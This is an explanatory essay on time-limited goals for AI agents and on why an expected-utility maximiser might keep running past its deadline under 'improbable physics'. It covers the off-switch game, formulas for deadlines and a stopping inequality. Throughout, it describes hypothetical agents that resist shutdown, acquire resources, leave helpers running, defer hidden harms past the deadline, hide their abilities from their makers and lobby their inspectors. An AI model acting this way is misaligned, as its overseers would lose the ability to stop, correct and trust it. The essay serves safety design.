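# Time-limited goals for AI agents and the problem of improbable physics

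## An AI told to stop after an hour

A time-limited goal depends only on what happens before a deadline, or requires the AI agent to be off after it. An agent is any system that chooses its actions by their likely effects, and the deadline, T, is the time at which its designers mean it to stop. For example, a firm might set an agent to look for errors in its accounts for one hour and then switch itself off. Such goals appeal to people who worry about very capable machines, because a machine that reliably stops after an hour has only an hour in which to do damage.

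The difficulty arises if the agent maximises expected utility, as the standard model of rational choice in economics and much of AI theory assumes. Such an agent can have a reason to keep running after T even when it is nearly certain that T has come. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who trained as a physicist, described this problem in a talk in March 2008 and credited Carl Shulman, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, with raising it. He posted an edited transcript, *AI and the Future of Human Morality*, on his website in February 2009.

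### Utility, credence and expected utility

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. When writers in this field say that a machine "wants" something, they mean only that its utility function gives that outcome a high number. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Tim Tyler, in *Stopping Superintelligence*, describes an agent that maximizes expected utility as running a loop in which it considers its possible actions, computes their consequences, rates the outcomes, performs the highest-rated action and starts again.

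Suppose the accounting agent's utility is the number of errors it finds. It can read the ledgers line by line and find 10 errors for certain, or it can run a quicker statistical search that it estimates has a 30 per cent chance of finding 40 errors and a 70 per cent chance of finding 2. Reading line by line has an expected utility of 10, and the search has 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 2 = 13.4. The agent therefore runs the search, even though the search will probably find fewer errors. The less likely outcome decides the choice because it is large, and this causes the problem of stopping.

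Omohundro's argument that a machine would choose in this way relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s and later economists extended. On his reading, a rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function and a set of probabilities, which it revises by Bayes' theorem, the rule for changing a probability given new evidence. An agent that doesn't behave this way can waste resources. Omohundro gives the example of someone who prefers Palo Alto to San Francisco, San Francisco to Berkeley, and Berkeley to Palo Alto, and who therefore drives in circles burning fuel. He expects that a machine able to rewrite its own program would remove such faults, but the theorem does not prove this.

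In the model, the utility function represents the agent's desires, the credences represent its beliefs, and evidence changes only the beliefs. Omohundro calls this separation "absolutely fundamental", and it becomes important later in his talk.

### Why most goals favour staying on

Without a deadline, the accounting agent can either switch off after an hour and find no more errors, or carry on. Suppose it expects a 50 per cent chance of working another eight hours, finding 10 errors an hour, and a 50 per cent chance of being unplugged at once. Carrying on then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 80 = 40, while switching off has 0. If the agent can raise its chance of working those eight hours to 90 per cent, the expected utility of carrying on rises to 72. It therefore has a reason to avoid being unplugged, even though nobody programmed it to want to survive.

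Omohundro (2008) warned that a chess robot built without special precautions would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning subgoals that help with almost any goal and that a system will therefore pursue unless something in its design contradicts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a version in which the robot's owner keeps trying to unplug it. The robot then has a reason to stop him permanently, because a utility function about chess attaches no negative weight to murder.

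In Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point with the example of a robot told only to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch. Russell stresses that self-preservation is neither innate in the machine nor built in by people.

Some have argued that a machine has no reason to resist shutdown unless a programmer gives it an instinct for self-preservation. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2016) turns this dispute into a small formal game. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount to a human. It can act at once, announce the plan and let the human press the off switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If the robot is certain that the action is worth 10, and the human presses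 the switch by mistake one time in ten, then waiting is worth 9 on average and acting at once is worth 10. In general, a robot certain of its objective does best to leave the decision to the human only if the human never makes this kind of mistake. For a robot that is unsure what the human wants, a press of the switch is evidence that the plan was bad, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch working as long as the human is a good enough judge.

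The model answers the sceptics for agents that fit its assumptions, but it doesn't show how many real machines do. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found Omohundro's arguments compelling but mainly philosophical, so they also built a formal model of the drives.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, says that the drives do not apply to a few "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off. A time-limited goal lies somewhere between that and ordinary chess. The agent's job gives it a reason to stay on, and the deadline should take that reason away. Suppose the accounting agent gets nothing for errors it finds after T, and loses 5 for running late. Once the hour is up, carrying on has a utility of −5 and switching off has 0, so on these figures the agent switches off and the off-switch problem does not arise.

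### The chess machine that runs for a year

Omohundro says in his talk that he too at first expected it to be trivial to describe a system that was smart but definitely harmless. The machine he describes must run on one particular piece of hardware, and only for a year. It spends the year studying chess, plays the reigning world champion at the end, and then turns itself off. The utility function enforces these limits by rating it as equally terrible if the machine ever leaves its hardware or fails to turn itself off after the year.

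Shulman's objection concerns the moment just before the machine turns itself off. The machine assigns some probability to its model of reality being wrong. Its opponent may have been an impostor rather than the champion, the match may have taken place in a simulation, or space and time may differ from the machine's model of them, so that a year has not passed. Each of these is very unlikely, but there are a great many such possibilities. If the machine turns itself off while one of them is true, it loses its chance to do what its goal requires. Shulman therefore argues that even a small chance of error makes it better for the machine to investigate than to stop.

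Apparent physics is the world as the agent's best-supported theory and its own records describe it, including its clock, memory and resources. Improbable physics is any hypothesis with very low credence under which the world differs from apparent physics in a way that changes what the agent can gain. This includes hypotheses that break no law of nature. An impostor at the chessboard, for example, has the same effect on the calculation as a fault in the theory of time, because in both cases the job is unfinished although the machine's records show it as done.

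Omohundro argued that such doubts are reasonable. He recalled Lord Kelvin's supposed remark in 1900, just before relativity and quantum mechanics, that physics had nothing new left to discover. He also cited dark matter and dark energy, the failure to unify quantum field theory with general relativity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that, on certain assumptions, we probably live in a simulation. Some of his evidence is weaker, such as experiments in which people's intentions seem to affect random number generators, but the objection does not depend on any single example. It requires only that the agent never assign a credence of exactly zero to being mistaken. An agent that learns from evidence has good reason to avoid zeros, because Bayes' theorem can never raise a credence that starts at zero.

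Omohundro was most troubled by the scale of the possible result. He said that a very intelligent machine that must check what is real before it shuts down might use up all the resources in the universe on its investigations, even though its goal was only to play chess on one computer for a year.

The objection may not defeat this particular machine as clearly as the talk suggests. Omohundro's utility function makes it terrible to run late or to leave the hardware, and a machine that took over the universe to check its clock would do both. Investigating would be worthwhile only if the gain on the improbable hypotheses, multiplied by the machine's tiny credence in them, exceeded these two penalties, which the designer could make as large as he liked. Omohundro gives no numbers. He speaks of "potential consequences" so great that the machine might investigate them, but losing one game against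 the champion is a small loss. The objection is strongest where a goal has no upper limit on what the agent could gain in some strange world, and Omohundro's wording leaves open whether his machine's goal has such a limit.

The wording of the objection is also his, not Shulman's. Shulman's own paper on the drives, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), is instead about when a powerful AI would expect more from conflict with humanity than from cooperation. One of its suggestions is relevant to stopping: if robustly safe systems prove infeasible, designers could still reduce the risk by building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy.

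### No utility in any other world

Omohundro considered one possible fix, in which the designer changes the utility function so that the machine gets no utility if the world is not the way we think it is.

To see why this might work, suppose the machine can either stop or investigate at time T. If apparent physics is right, stopping is worth 10 and investigating is worth 5, because investigating makes the machine late. If apparent physics is wrong, the new rule makes both actions worth 0. If p is the machine's credence in apparent physics, stopping has an expected utility of 10p and investigating has 5p. The strange worlds no longer affect the comparison, so stopping is better for any p above zero and the machine turns itself off.

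But the same arithmetic has the odd consequence that the machine has no reason to test whether apparent physics is right, and this is where Omohundro's doubts begin. Suppose a test would settle the question for certain but lower the machine's utility by 1. If apparent physics is right, the machine has given up utility to confirm what it was already acting on. If apparent physics is wrong, the machine learns that nothing it can do has any value. The test can only reduce its utility, so the machine will not run it, however likely it thinks it is that apparent physics is wrong. Omohundro writes that a rational agent in this position "might not have an interest in finding out" that it is outside the high-utility world.

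He illustrated the point with *The Matrix*, in which people unknowingly live in a computer simulation. One pill lets a person stay in the pleasant simulation, and another reveals the unpleasant real world. (Omohundro swaps the colours of the pills.) Tyler's summary of the talk compares the machine to Cypher, a character who has seen the real world and would like to return to the simulation. Like Cypher, the repaired machine gains nothing from the truth, but Cypher knows the truth and gets pleasure inside the simulation, whereas the machine gets nothing if it is in one.

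Omohundro concluded from this that a system's utilities might affect how it updates its beliefs, which would break the separation between desires and beliefs that the model depends on. The argument does not support a conclusion that strong. In the example above, the machine's utilities do not affect its updating. It can follow Bayes' theorem perfectly, reach a credence of 0.99 that it lives in a simulation, and still turn itself off at T, because only the remaining 0.01 affects its choice. Its utility function determines which evidence it will spend resources to gather and which of its beliefs it acts on. This is strange, and it could be dangerous in a machine that has other work to do, but it may be what the designer wants if the only aim is to get the machine to stop.

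Omohundro called the consequence disturbing, said he did not know what to make of it, and moved on to other subjects. Tyler thinks the objection fails earlier, because designers can set the utility of being off as they please.

### Why an agent that is almost sure should hesitate

This puzzle is harder to explain than the familiar one about off switches. Russell's coffee robot resists shutdown because shutdown would defeat its goal. For the machine in Omohundro's talk, shutting down is part of the goal, and no human is trying to interrupt it. It gives a credence of, say, 0.999999 to the claim that the year is over and the match has been played. A person that confident would stop, so the puzzle is why the machine would hesitate.

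An expected-utility maximiser weighs every hypothesis to which it gives any credence, rather than settling on one as true and acting on it. It multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. Even a one-in-a-million chance that the hour is not over therefore enters the sum, along with everything the machine could still gain in that case. If that gain is large enough, its product with the tiny probability outweighs the small penalty for stopping late. Switching off is also the one action the machine cannot take back, so it could not correct the mistake if it stopped too early, whereas waiting another minute incurs at most a minute's penalty and leaves it able to stop.

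The hesitation also has no natural end. A sensible agent might check a second clock before it switches off forever, and no designer would mind. But some doubt would remain, because a simulation could supply two clocks as easily as one. The agent then faces the same choice as before, with slightly less doubt and the same large gain. More checks will end the hesitation only if they reduce the doubt faster than the remaining gain can make up for, and for some hypotheses no check the agent could make would reduce it at all.

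This uncertainty differs from the kind in the off-switch game, where Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make a robot more willing to accept shutdown by leaving it unsure about its objective. Shulman's machine knows its objective exactly but is unsure about the world, and this uncertainty makes shutdown less likely. A designer therefore cannot solve the problem by making a machine more or less uncertain in general.

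The designer must therefore start by specifying what counts as being off, what the agent loses by being late, and whether anything that happens after T has value for it. Omohundro's sketch leaves much of this vague, and until it is specified nobody can say whether Shulman's objection applies. The designer can then calculate how much weight improbable physics carries when the agent decides whether to shut down. If it carries enough to keep the agent running, the designer must choose a repair, such as Omohundro's rule about other worlds, and then check whether that repair gives the agent any new reason to misbehave.

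The last check is to compare the argument with machines that people have built. In another talk that month, Omohundro said he did not care whether a system ran on neural nets, production systems or theorem provers, since all of them face the same pressures. But developers train large neural networks rather than writing explicit utility functions into them, so experiments are needed to find out how closely the trained networks resemble the agent in the argument.

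## Choosing how to write the time limit

A designer can translate "work for an hour and then stop" into a utility function in several ways, which lead to different behaviour when the hour ends. Suppose for now that apparent physics is certain, so the agent's clock is right and its records are true. The accounting agent earns one point of utility for each error it finds. Let u₁ be the utility it earns in its first minute, u₂ the utility it earns in its second minute, and so on.

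### A cut-off, a discount or a payoff for being off

A hard cut-off adds up what the agent earns until the deadline and ignores everything later:

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, give their theoretical agent a fixed lifetime of this kind. It values every step up to the last one, after which they say it is "presumably" retired. But nothing in the formula retires it. After T every action is worth zero, so the agent has no reason either to stay on or to switch off. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, a mathematical study of how agents weigh later rewards, let an arbitrary rule choose among equally good plans, and after a hard cut-off all plans are equally good. The accounting agent might still be reading ledgers at minute 61 because nobody programmed it to leave the loop.

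The hard cut-off changes what the agent does before the deadline. Suppose it finds 10 errors an hour and could spend 10 minutes breaking into a second computer, which would double its speed. With an hour left, the break-in raises its total from 10 errors to about 17. With 15 minutes left, the break-in would lower the number it can still find from 2.5 to about 1.7. Once only 20 minutes remain, the agent gains nothing from acquiring more resources that take this long to get.

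Discounting multiplies each later minute by a further factor d, a number between 0 and 1:

U = u₁ + d·u₂ + d²·u₃ + …

If d is 0.9, an error found an hour from now counts for less than 0.2 per cent of an error found at once. This looks like a soft deadline, but when the hour is up the agent compares only the things it can still affect. Discounting has shrunk all of them by the same factor, and as Lattimore and Hutter point out, multiplying every weight by one number leaves the order of the agent's plans unchanged. At minute 60 an error in the next minute is still worth 0.9 of an error now, just as it was at the start. Lattimore and Hutter mention one way to justify such weights: the agent may have a fixed chance of dying at each step and not care what happens afterwards. With d at 0.9 that chance is one in ten per minute, so the agent always plans as if it had about ten minutes to live, however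 long it has already run. Discounting therefore makes an agent impatient without ever making it stop. (It also gives the agent a reason to look for time travel, because earlier outcomes count for more.)

To make the agent switch off, the designer has to reward it for being off:

U = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T + B, where the agent gets B only if it is off at every moment after T

Omohundro's chess machine has a goal of this kind, but with a terrible penalty for staying on instead of the payoff B for shutting down. An agent with this goal prepares for the deadline, so if shutting down takes two minutes, it starts two minutes early. A large B also makes it cautious about ordinary faults. Suppose that working through the last ten minutes would find 1.7 more errors, worth one point each, but add 0.2 percentage points to the chance that some process is still running after T. If B is 1,000, that risk lowers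 the expected score by 2 points, which is more than the 1.7 points gained, so the agent stops ten minutes early. Few designers would mind this, and some proposals go further by making shutdown the agent's whole goal.

Of these formulas, only the one that rewards the agent for being off gives it a reason to stop, but that formula depends on the terms "agent" and "off" without defining them.

### What counts as the agent

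Tyler puts this problem first in his analysis of how to stop a very capable machine. People usually think of themselves as whatever is inside their skin, but a machine has no such obvious boundary, because it can build other machines and hire people or firms to do its work. It has good reasons to do so before the deadline, since helpers let it achieve more and make it harder to disable in a single attack.

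Suppose that by minute 59 the accounting agent has rented ten servers and hired a freelance bookkeeper. If "off" refers only to the original program, the agent can collect B while the servers and the bookkeeper keep working. It neither gains nor loses from what they do after T, so it has no reason to spend its last minute stopping them.

Tyler's remedy is to widen the agent's sense of identity, so that it counts the machines it builds as part of its own body and makes sure they switch off when it does. The agent should treat subcontractors differently, keeping track of them and telling them to stop work when the time is up. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a later essay on building an AI with a shutdown button, assumes a similar boundary. In it, the goal that applies after someone presses the button "presumably" includes shutting down the AI's tools and children, but the essay sets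 this detail aside to focus on the button.

It is hard to define what counts as a helper. Any code the agent has written might count, and so might an idea it planted in the mind of an auditor who will act on it next week. A narrow definition leaves some of the agent's work running, while a very broad one leads the agent to target harmless files on other people's computers or, worse, the auditor. Designers can avoid some of these problems by limiting what the agent may build or hire, so that it has few things to stop.

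### What counts as off

An obvious way to define the time limit is to require the machine to take no positive action after the deadline. Tyler points out that this leaves "positive action" undefined and would probably lead the machine to destroy itself, because a destroyed machine is certain to stay off. That would waste the machine, and it could do wider harm if the machine used a violent method, such as the nuclear bomb in Tyler's example.

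This incentive comes from B, the reward for staying off forever. Suppose the accounting agent expects a 2 per cent chance that someone will turn it on again if it shuts down, and no chance if it wipes its disks and burns out its processor. If B is 1,000, destroying itself is worth 20 points more than shutting down, twice what it gets for an hour's work. Its owners are the people most likely to restart it. Tyler wants machines to stop partly so that people can reprogram and restart a misbehaving one, but B gives the machine a reason to prevent this.

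A designer could instead award B for being off during the first day after T, or write the definition so that a restart by the owners does not count against the agent. The shorter period weakens the incentive to self-destruct, but it also removes any reason for the agent to ensure it stays off on the second day. The exception for owners requires a definition of an authorised restart that the agent cannot satisfy by tricking or pressuring someone. Tyler sensibly advises specifying the off state "laboriously", but offers no specification.

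### Whether the goal should cover the time after the deadline

Even after the designer has settled both definitions, the goal may give the agent preferences about the world after T. For example, the firm might want its accounts to stay accurate for the rest of the year and so write a goal that rewards accuracy in December as well as today.

Tyler describes a dilemma. If the agent has preferences about what happens after its shutdown, it has a reason to influence those events in advance by building helpers or hiring subcontractors. The original machine shuts down on schedule, but its operations continue. In the accounting example, the agent might spend its hour setting up a permanent system to watch the ledgers and block any employee it considers careless.

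If the agent has no preferences about the time after T, it can benefit from deferring problems until after the deadline. Tyler's example is a machine that values nothing after the year 2100 and so has no proper concern for what its waste products will do to the environment after that. The accounting agent could rent computers on the firm's credit with the bill due tomorrow, or run a quick search that leaves the ledgers unusable by the morning. It could do this without disliking the firm, because gains today count toward its goal and damage tomorrow doesn't count against it.

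Tyler compares this with antagonistic pleiotropy, a biological theory of ageing. On this theory, natural selection acts weakly on harm that appears late in life, so genes that cause such harm can persist, and bodies decline with age. The comparison explains the pressure well, but an agent that plans could exploit its deadline much faster than evolution does, because it can deliberately look for delayed harms.

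He adds that the dilemma arises only if the machine has some idea of when it will be switched off. If humans may stop it at any time, it can't hide its damage by delaying it until after a known date. But this approach gives up the fixed deadline and brings back the off-switch problem.

Another option is to make the agent look past the deadline only in order to leave the future as it was. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose a utility function of the form

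U = u − μR

where u measures success at the job, R measures the agent's impact on the world, and μ sets how much that impact matters. To calculate R, the agent compares the world in which it runs with the world in which nobody managed to turn it on. Armstrong and Levinstein make this second world a real possibility by sending the starting signal through a wire that has a tiny chance of failing. In one version, R concerns a slice of the future perhaps 50 years later, and measures how much the probabilities of events in that slice depend on whether the agent ran. They also put an upper limit on u, and make it fairly easy for the agent to get close to that limit, so that a huge success at the job cannot make up for a huge impact.

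This penalty addresses both sides of Tyler's dilemma, because hidden waste and a permanent organisation of helpers would both leave traces in the later world. But every action changes the future slightly, and the changes compound. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an ideal observer with access to the whole slice might always be able to tell that the AI had run, so they also suggest measuring how much of the slice the observer would need to see. The firm wants the corrected accounts to last, which a blanket penalty would count as impact, so Armstrong and Levinstein discuss ways to let particular intended effects through. Even then, an agent penalised for its traces could gain by removing them after T, so it would have reason to build a helper that removed more traces than it left.

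### A quiet period before shutdown

Tyler suggests a simpler precaution. Before the machine switches off, it should enter a "quiescent" state, in which its utility depends on not doing the things that earned it utility before. If the accounting agent worked for 50 minutes, for example, it could spend the last ten losing points for every ledger that it or its helpers opened. It would then have a reason to stop the servers and the bookkeeper while it could still check that they had stopped. Tyler hopes that a machine that is doing nothing when it switches off will continue to do nothing.

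A new incentive that simply reversed the old goal would be dangerous, because an agent that had gained points for finding errors would then gain points for hiding them again. The new incentive has to reward inactivity without giving the agent a reason to undo the work it has already done.

Another objection is that an agent that knows its goal will change when the quiet period begins at minute 50 might first erase its records of its helpers, so that it could not find them when it had to stop them. The best reply is that the goal need not change. A single utility function can reward finding errors until minute 50 and inactivity afterwards, and the agent can maximise the sum of both from the start. Such an agent would lose points if its helpers kept working through the quiet period, so it would have a reason to keep track of them. This works only if the points depend on what the helpers actually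 do, because an agent that loses points only for the helpers it knows about has an incentive to forget them. It also fails if the designer replaces one utility function with another at minute 50, because until then the agent has no reason to care how well it will score on the second.

Even if the goal covers a quiet period after T, the agent can tell its helpers to sleep for ten minutes and then resume. Tyler's last precaution is that people should not leave the machine running for long without turning it off and inspecting it, which may catch some of these failures. He expects owners to resist this because the machine will be so useful. Inspections also let the machine communicate with its inspectors, who will read the records and messages it leaves. It could use these to argue for a longer run next time.

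Tyler concludes that building a machine that switches itself off at a set time is a "reasonably tractable" engineering problem, and that his precautions would be effective but would not remove all risk. Building such a machine is probably easier than giving a machine a full set of human values, the alternative he has in mind. But only argument supports the precautions, and each one adds another definition that the designer has to get right.

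### Which clock and whose hour

T is a reading on some clock, and the designer has to specify which one. A limit on processor steps restricts how much the agent can compute, but lets it spread those steps over a year. A limit measured by a clock in the firm's office prevents this, but an agent that moves to faster hardware can do far more within the same hour.

Relativity adds another complication, because clocks that move at different speeds or sit in different gravitational fields record different amounts of time. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) considers an artificial general intelligence (AGI) whose preferences depend on how much time has passed since its creation. The AGI might travel at close to the speed of light, or go near a black hole, to change how much time elapses for it. If it sent a copy of itself on a fast journey to another solar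 system, the copy would return having experienced less time, and the two might disagree about what to do. The same effect could stretch a deadline set by the agent's own clock, since at 99 per cent of the speed of light an hour on that clock lasts about seven hours on Earth.

A precise time limit needs a frame of reference, even though ordinary software won't travel at relativistic speeds. Armstrong has described an AI confined to a box for one hour, with the limit expressed as a region of spacetime. The region can include everything inside the box between two readings of a clock beside it. Observers moving at different speeds will disagree about how long the interval lasted, but they will agree about which events happened inside the region. An agent gains no extra time by leaving the box, because whatever it does elsewhere falls outside the region.

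In this example, Armstrong explicitly assumes that the AI has no powers beyond known physics. This excludes many of the possibilities that trouble Shulman, such as an agent finding a way to extend the region or act on it from outside. But the agent still has to infer from clocks and other evidence whether it has crossed the region's boundary.

### Deadlines that move with the agent

A one-hour limit can mean either a fixed deadline or a window that moves forward with time. An agent that starts at noon with a fixed deadline cares about what happens until one o'clock. An agent with a moving window always cares about the next 60 minutes, so at 12.40 it cares about what happens until 1.40. At noon the two agents have identical preferences, and a designer who watched only their first few decisions could not tell them apart.

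A fixed deadline and a moving window differ more and more as the hour passes. The agent with the fixed deadline loses its reason to break into a second computer when 20 minutes remain. The agent with the moving window always has a full hour left, so the break-in is always worthwhile. The moving window also makes the agent put off its own shutdown forever. Suppose it earns 1 point for each minute of work and 5 points, once, for switching off. The best plan within its window is to work for 59 minutes and switch off in the last one, for 64 points. A minute later the window has moved, and the best plan is again to work for 59 minutes first.

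Lattimore and Hutter give a starker example. Their agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows as it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that looks only two steps ahead waits at the first step because it plans to collect 2/3 at the second. At the second step it plans to collect 3/4 at the third, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. An agent that discounts by 0.9 per step collects 3/4 at the third step, because waiting longer would lose more to discounting than it gained. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps waits until the tenth and collects 10/11.

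Economists call this behaviour time-inconsistency. The agent makes a plan, learns nothing new, and later prefers a different plan. This can happen even without a window. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an agent that divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives, a simple case of hyperbolic discounting. On Monday the agent considers a choice between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. The 16 is worth 8 to it and the 30 is worth 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is worth its full value and the 30 is worth 15, so it takes the 16. Miller and Yampolskiy stress that such an agent can still be rational in the economists' sense, because it always does what it most prefers at the time.

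Lattimore and Hutter prove exactly which ways of weighting time avoid the problem. An agent is time-consistent if, at any age, its weights on future dates are the weights it started with, multiplied by some constant. A fixed deadline passes this test, because at 12.40 the agent still gives full weight to the minutes before one o'clock and none to later ones. The moving window fails, because the minutes just after one o'clock had no weight at noon but have full weight at 12.40. If the weights depend only on how far away an outcome is, the only discounting that passes is by a constant factor per unit of time, a result they trace to Robert Strotz's work in 1955. They also prove that small departures from consistency cause only small losses, so rounding errors in the weights should matter little. They note that game-playing programs often look a fixed number of moves ahead without serious trouble,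 presumably because few games reward endless delay, whereas a shutdown does if the agent can always gain by postponing it.

The agent described so far has not noticed its inconsistency. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015), a mathematical paper on when to stop an activity, calls such an agent naive because it solves the problem afresh at each moment. A pre-committed agent forces its later selves to follow the original plan. A sophisticated agent predicts how its preferences will change and looks for a plan that none of its later selves would want to abandon.

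More foresight does not necessarily help the designer. *Time consistency and moving horizons for risk measures* (2009), a paper on investment decisions, argues that an investor who takes tomorrow's choices into account must also consider tomorrow's horizon, which lies a day further off. Repeating this reasoning for each following day extends the horizon into the distant future. A sophisticated accounting agent might still give no weight to next month, but it would have to plan for it, so a short window would no longer keep the agent's planning short.

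A capable machine could also act against its later selves. Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that it might reduce its future self's intelligence, restrict its resources or corrupt the information that reaches it. It might instead rewrite its own utility function to keep its current weights. An agent with a moving window that did this at noon would keep its noon weights and so end up with a fixed deadline of one o'clock. That would be a surprisingly good result, but a designer can hardly rely on a machine to rewrite its own goals at the right moment. Among the reasons Miller and Yampolskiy list for why it might not are that its makers may have locked the utility function, or that the machine may want to hide from them that it can change it.

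One recommendation is that programmers who can choose a utility function should choose a time-consistent one. This rules out a moving window. Constant discounting is time-consistent, but it never ends, so it doesn't suit an agent that has to stop. That leaves a fixed deadline for the work and a separate reward for being off afterwards, both tied to a stated clock.

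## Calculating how much improbable physics counts

A fixed deadline and a separate reward for being off will make the accounting agent stop if its clock and records are accurate, but no agent can be certain that they are. To predict whether the agent will still stop, the designer has to compare what it could gain by continuing if either is wrong with what it would lose by continuing if both are right.

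### The stopping inequality

Suppose the clock shows that the hour is over, and the agent can either switch off or carry on. Let p now stand for its credence in improbable physics, so that its credence in apparent physics is 1 − p. Let G be the utility it gains by carrying on if improbable physics is true, and L the utility it loses by carrying on if apparent physics is true. Carrying on then changes its expected utility by

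pG − (1 − p)L

The agent carries on whenever this is above zero, which means whenever pG > (1 − p)L. Adding pL to both sides gives p(G + L) > L, so the agent carries on if p is above the threshold

p* = L / (G + L)

If being late costs one point, the thresholds are as follows.

| Gain if improbable physics is true (G) | Loss if it is false (L) | Threshold (p*) | About as likely as |
|---|---|---|---|
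| 10 | 1 | 1 in 11 | three or four heads in a row |
| 1 million | 1 | about 1 in a million | 20 heads in a row |
| 1 billion | 1 | about 1 in a billion | 30 heads in a row |

Tyler objected to Omohundro's argument, saying that a correctly built agent would stay on because of its doubts only if it had good evidence for them. He is right if the gain is 10, because the agent then needs a credence above 9 per cent, which it would hardly reach without some sign that its clock had failed. But if the gain is a billion, he is wrong, because a doubt of two in a billion is enough and an agent could easily have that much with no evidence of a fault. Omohundro and Tyler disagree about how large G is compared with L, and neither gives a figure.

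The inequality depends only on the ratio of G to L, so a penalty that seems severe may have little effect when G is much larger. If G is a billion, raising L from 1 to 1,000 raises the threshold from one in a billion to one in a million. A designer setting a penalty for lateness therefore needs to know the largest possible G to work out how much doubt the agent can have and still stop.

Improbable physics also covers many hypotheses, and their contributions add up. Suppose the agent considers a thousand of them, each with a credence of one in a billion and a gain of 2 million points. Each contributes only 0.002 points, but the total is 2 points, which outweighs a loss of 1, so the agent carries on. Ruling out any ten of them would not change its decision.

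### When being late costs nothing

The table assumes that the agent loses something by being late. Under a hard cut-off, nothing after T counts, so the loss L is zero and so is the threshold. Any positive credence in improbable physics is then enough to keep the agent running, however small the gain.

An agent that is certain of apparent physics is indifferent after a hard cut-off, but the smallest doubt breaks the tie. For any action a, the agent's expected utility after T is

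p × (utility of a if improbable physics is true) + (1 − p) × 0

Since p multiplies the score of every action, it doesn't affect which action scores highest. The agent therefore behaves exactly as if it were certain that improbable physics was true. It might be 99.9999% confident that the hour is over and still use all its resources on the one-in-a-million chance that it isn't.

The agent's credence in each strange hypothesis does affect which one it pursues first, and as its checks remove ordinary doubts, it moves on to stranger ones. Suppose it gives a one-in-a-million chance that its clock is ten minutes fast, which would leave it time to find 1.7 errors, and a one-in-a-trillion chance that it can travel back to the start of the hour and find another 10. The clock hypothesis is worth more, so the agent compares its clock with a second one, which looks like sensible engineering. If the two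 agree, its credence in a fast clock might fall to one in a trillion, and time travel would then be worth more.

It also has no reason to be careful while it does this, since damage to the firm after T doesn't count against it. This makes Omohundro's worry about a machine that uses up the universe's resources more plausible for an agent with a hard cut-off than for his chess machine, which would be severely penalized for running late.

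A reward for being off makes L positive, but a badly written reward can bring the problem back. Suppose the agent gets B only if it is off at every moment after T, and the shutdown takes one second too long. The agent has then lost B for good and loses nothing more by staying on for a minute or a century, so L is zero again and any doubt, however small, is enough to determine its choice. The designer can avoid this by reducing the agent's reward for each further minute it runs, so that after T, stopping sooner is always better.

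### Where the gain comes from

The simplest hypotheses are that the agent's clock or memory is wrong. If the clock is ten minutes fast, the agent can gain at most the 1.7 errors it would find in that time. With a penalty of 5 for running late, it stops unless it is about 75 per cent sure (5/6.7) that the clock is fast. A false memory could matter more, because if the agent's records of an hour's work were planted and the hour has yet to begin, it could gain all 10 errors, and the threshold falls to one in three. These doubts are harmless as long as the penalty is of the same order as the value of an hour's work, and checking a second clock or rechecking the ledgers will usually settle them.

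If the agent could reach the past, it could earn its whole score again or improve on it. It could also return to the first minute with everything it had built since, including a century's worth of computers. The number of errors in the ledgers would then limit the gain, since even a perfect search can't find more errors than there are.

Known physics might also be wrong about how much energy an agent can collect, or how much computation it can do in a minute. Extra resources are useless to a time-limited agent once the deadline has passed, so these hypotheses matter only in combination with another, such as a faulty clock. If the two are independent, the agent multiplies its credences in them. For example, a credence of one in a million that the hour is not over and a credence of one in a billion that unlimited computation is possible give a combined credence of one in 10¹⁵. Even at that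 credence, the gain may be enormous if the goal counts errors in any ledger, because the agent could then write faulty ledgers and correct them. If it could correct 10²⁰ errors, the combined hypothesis would be worth 100,000 points in expectation.

The world might also be a simulation, in which case any of the other gains could be possible. The people running it could reset its clock, restore an earlier state or give the agent more computing power than its apparent universe contains. Tyler suggests making the utility of being switched off higher than that of concluding that the world is an illusion. If the reward for being off also applies inside a simulation, and exceeds anything the agent could earn there by carrying on, then G is negative and the agent stops, whatever its credence that it is in a simulation. But the designer can set the reward high enough only if there is a limit to what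 the agent could earn, and a simulation may have no such limit.

### Searching for a way back in time

In 2015, Armstrong considered an agent that discounts future value by 10 per cent a year and assigns a 0.1 per cent probability to time travel being possible. After about 70 years, anything the agent does is worth roughly 0.1 per cent of what it would have been worth at the start. From then on, the agent's best action is to search for a way to travel back and do its work when that work counted for more.

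Under constant discounting, an agent's ranking of its plans stays the same over time only if the agent cannot affect the past. A time machine would let the agent affect the early dates again, and those dates still have their full weight. An agent that later searches for one has not changed its mind, because at the start it would already have wanted its later self to search.

To calculate when the search begins, suppose that at time t the agent can do some work worth V before discounting. Discounting by a factor d per unit of time reduces this to dᵗV. The agent could instead put the same effort into a search that has a probability q of taking it back to the start, where the same work would be worth V. The search is worth qV, so it is the better choice when q > dᵗ. Taking logarithms gives the time after which this is true:

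t* = ln(1/q) / ln(1/d)

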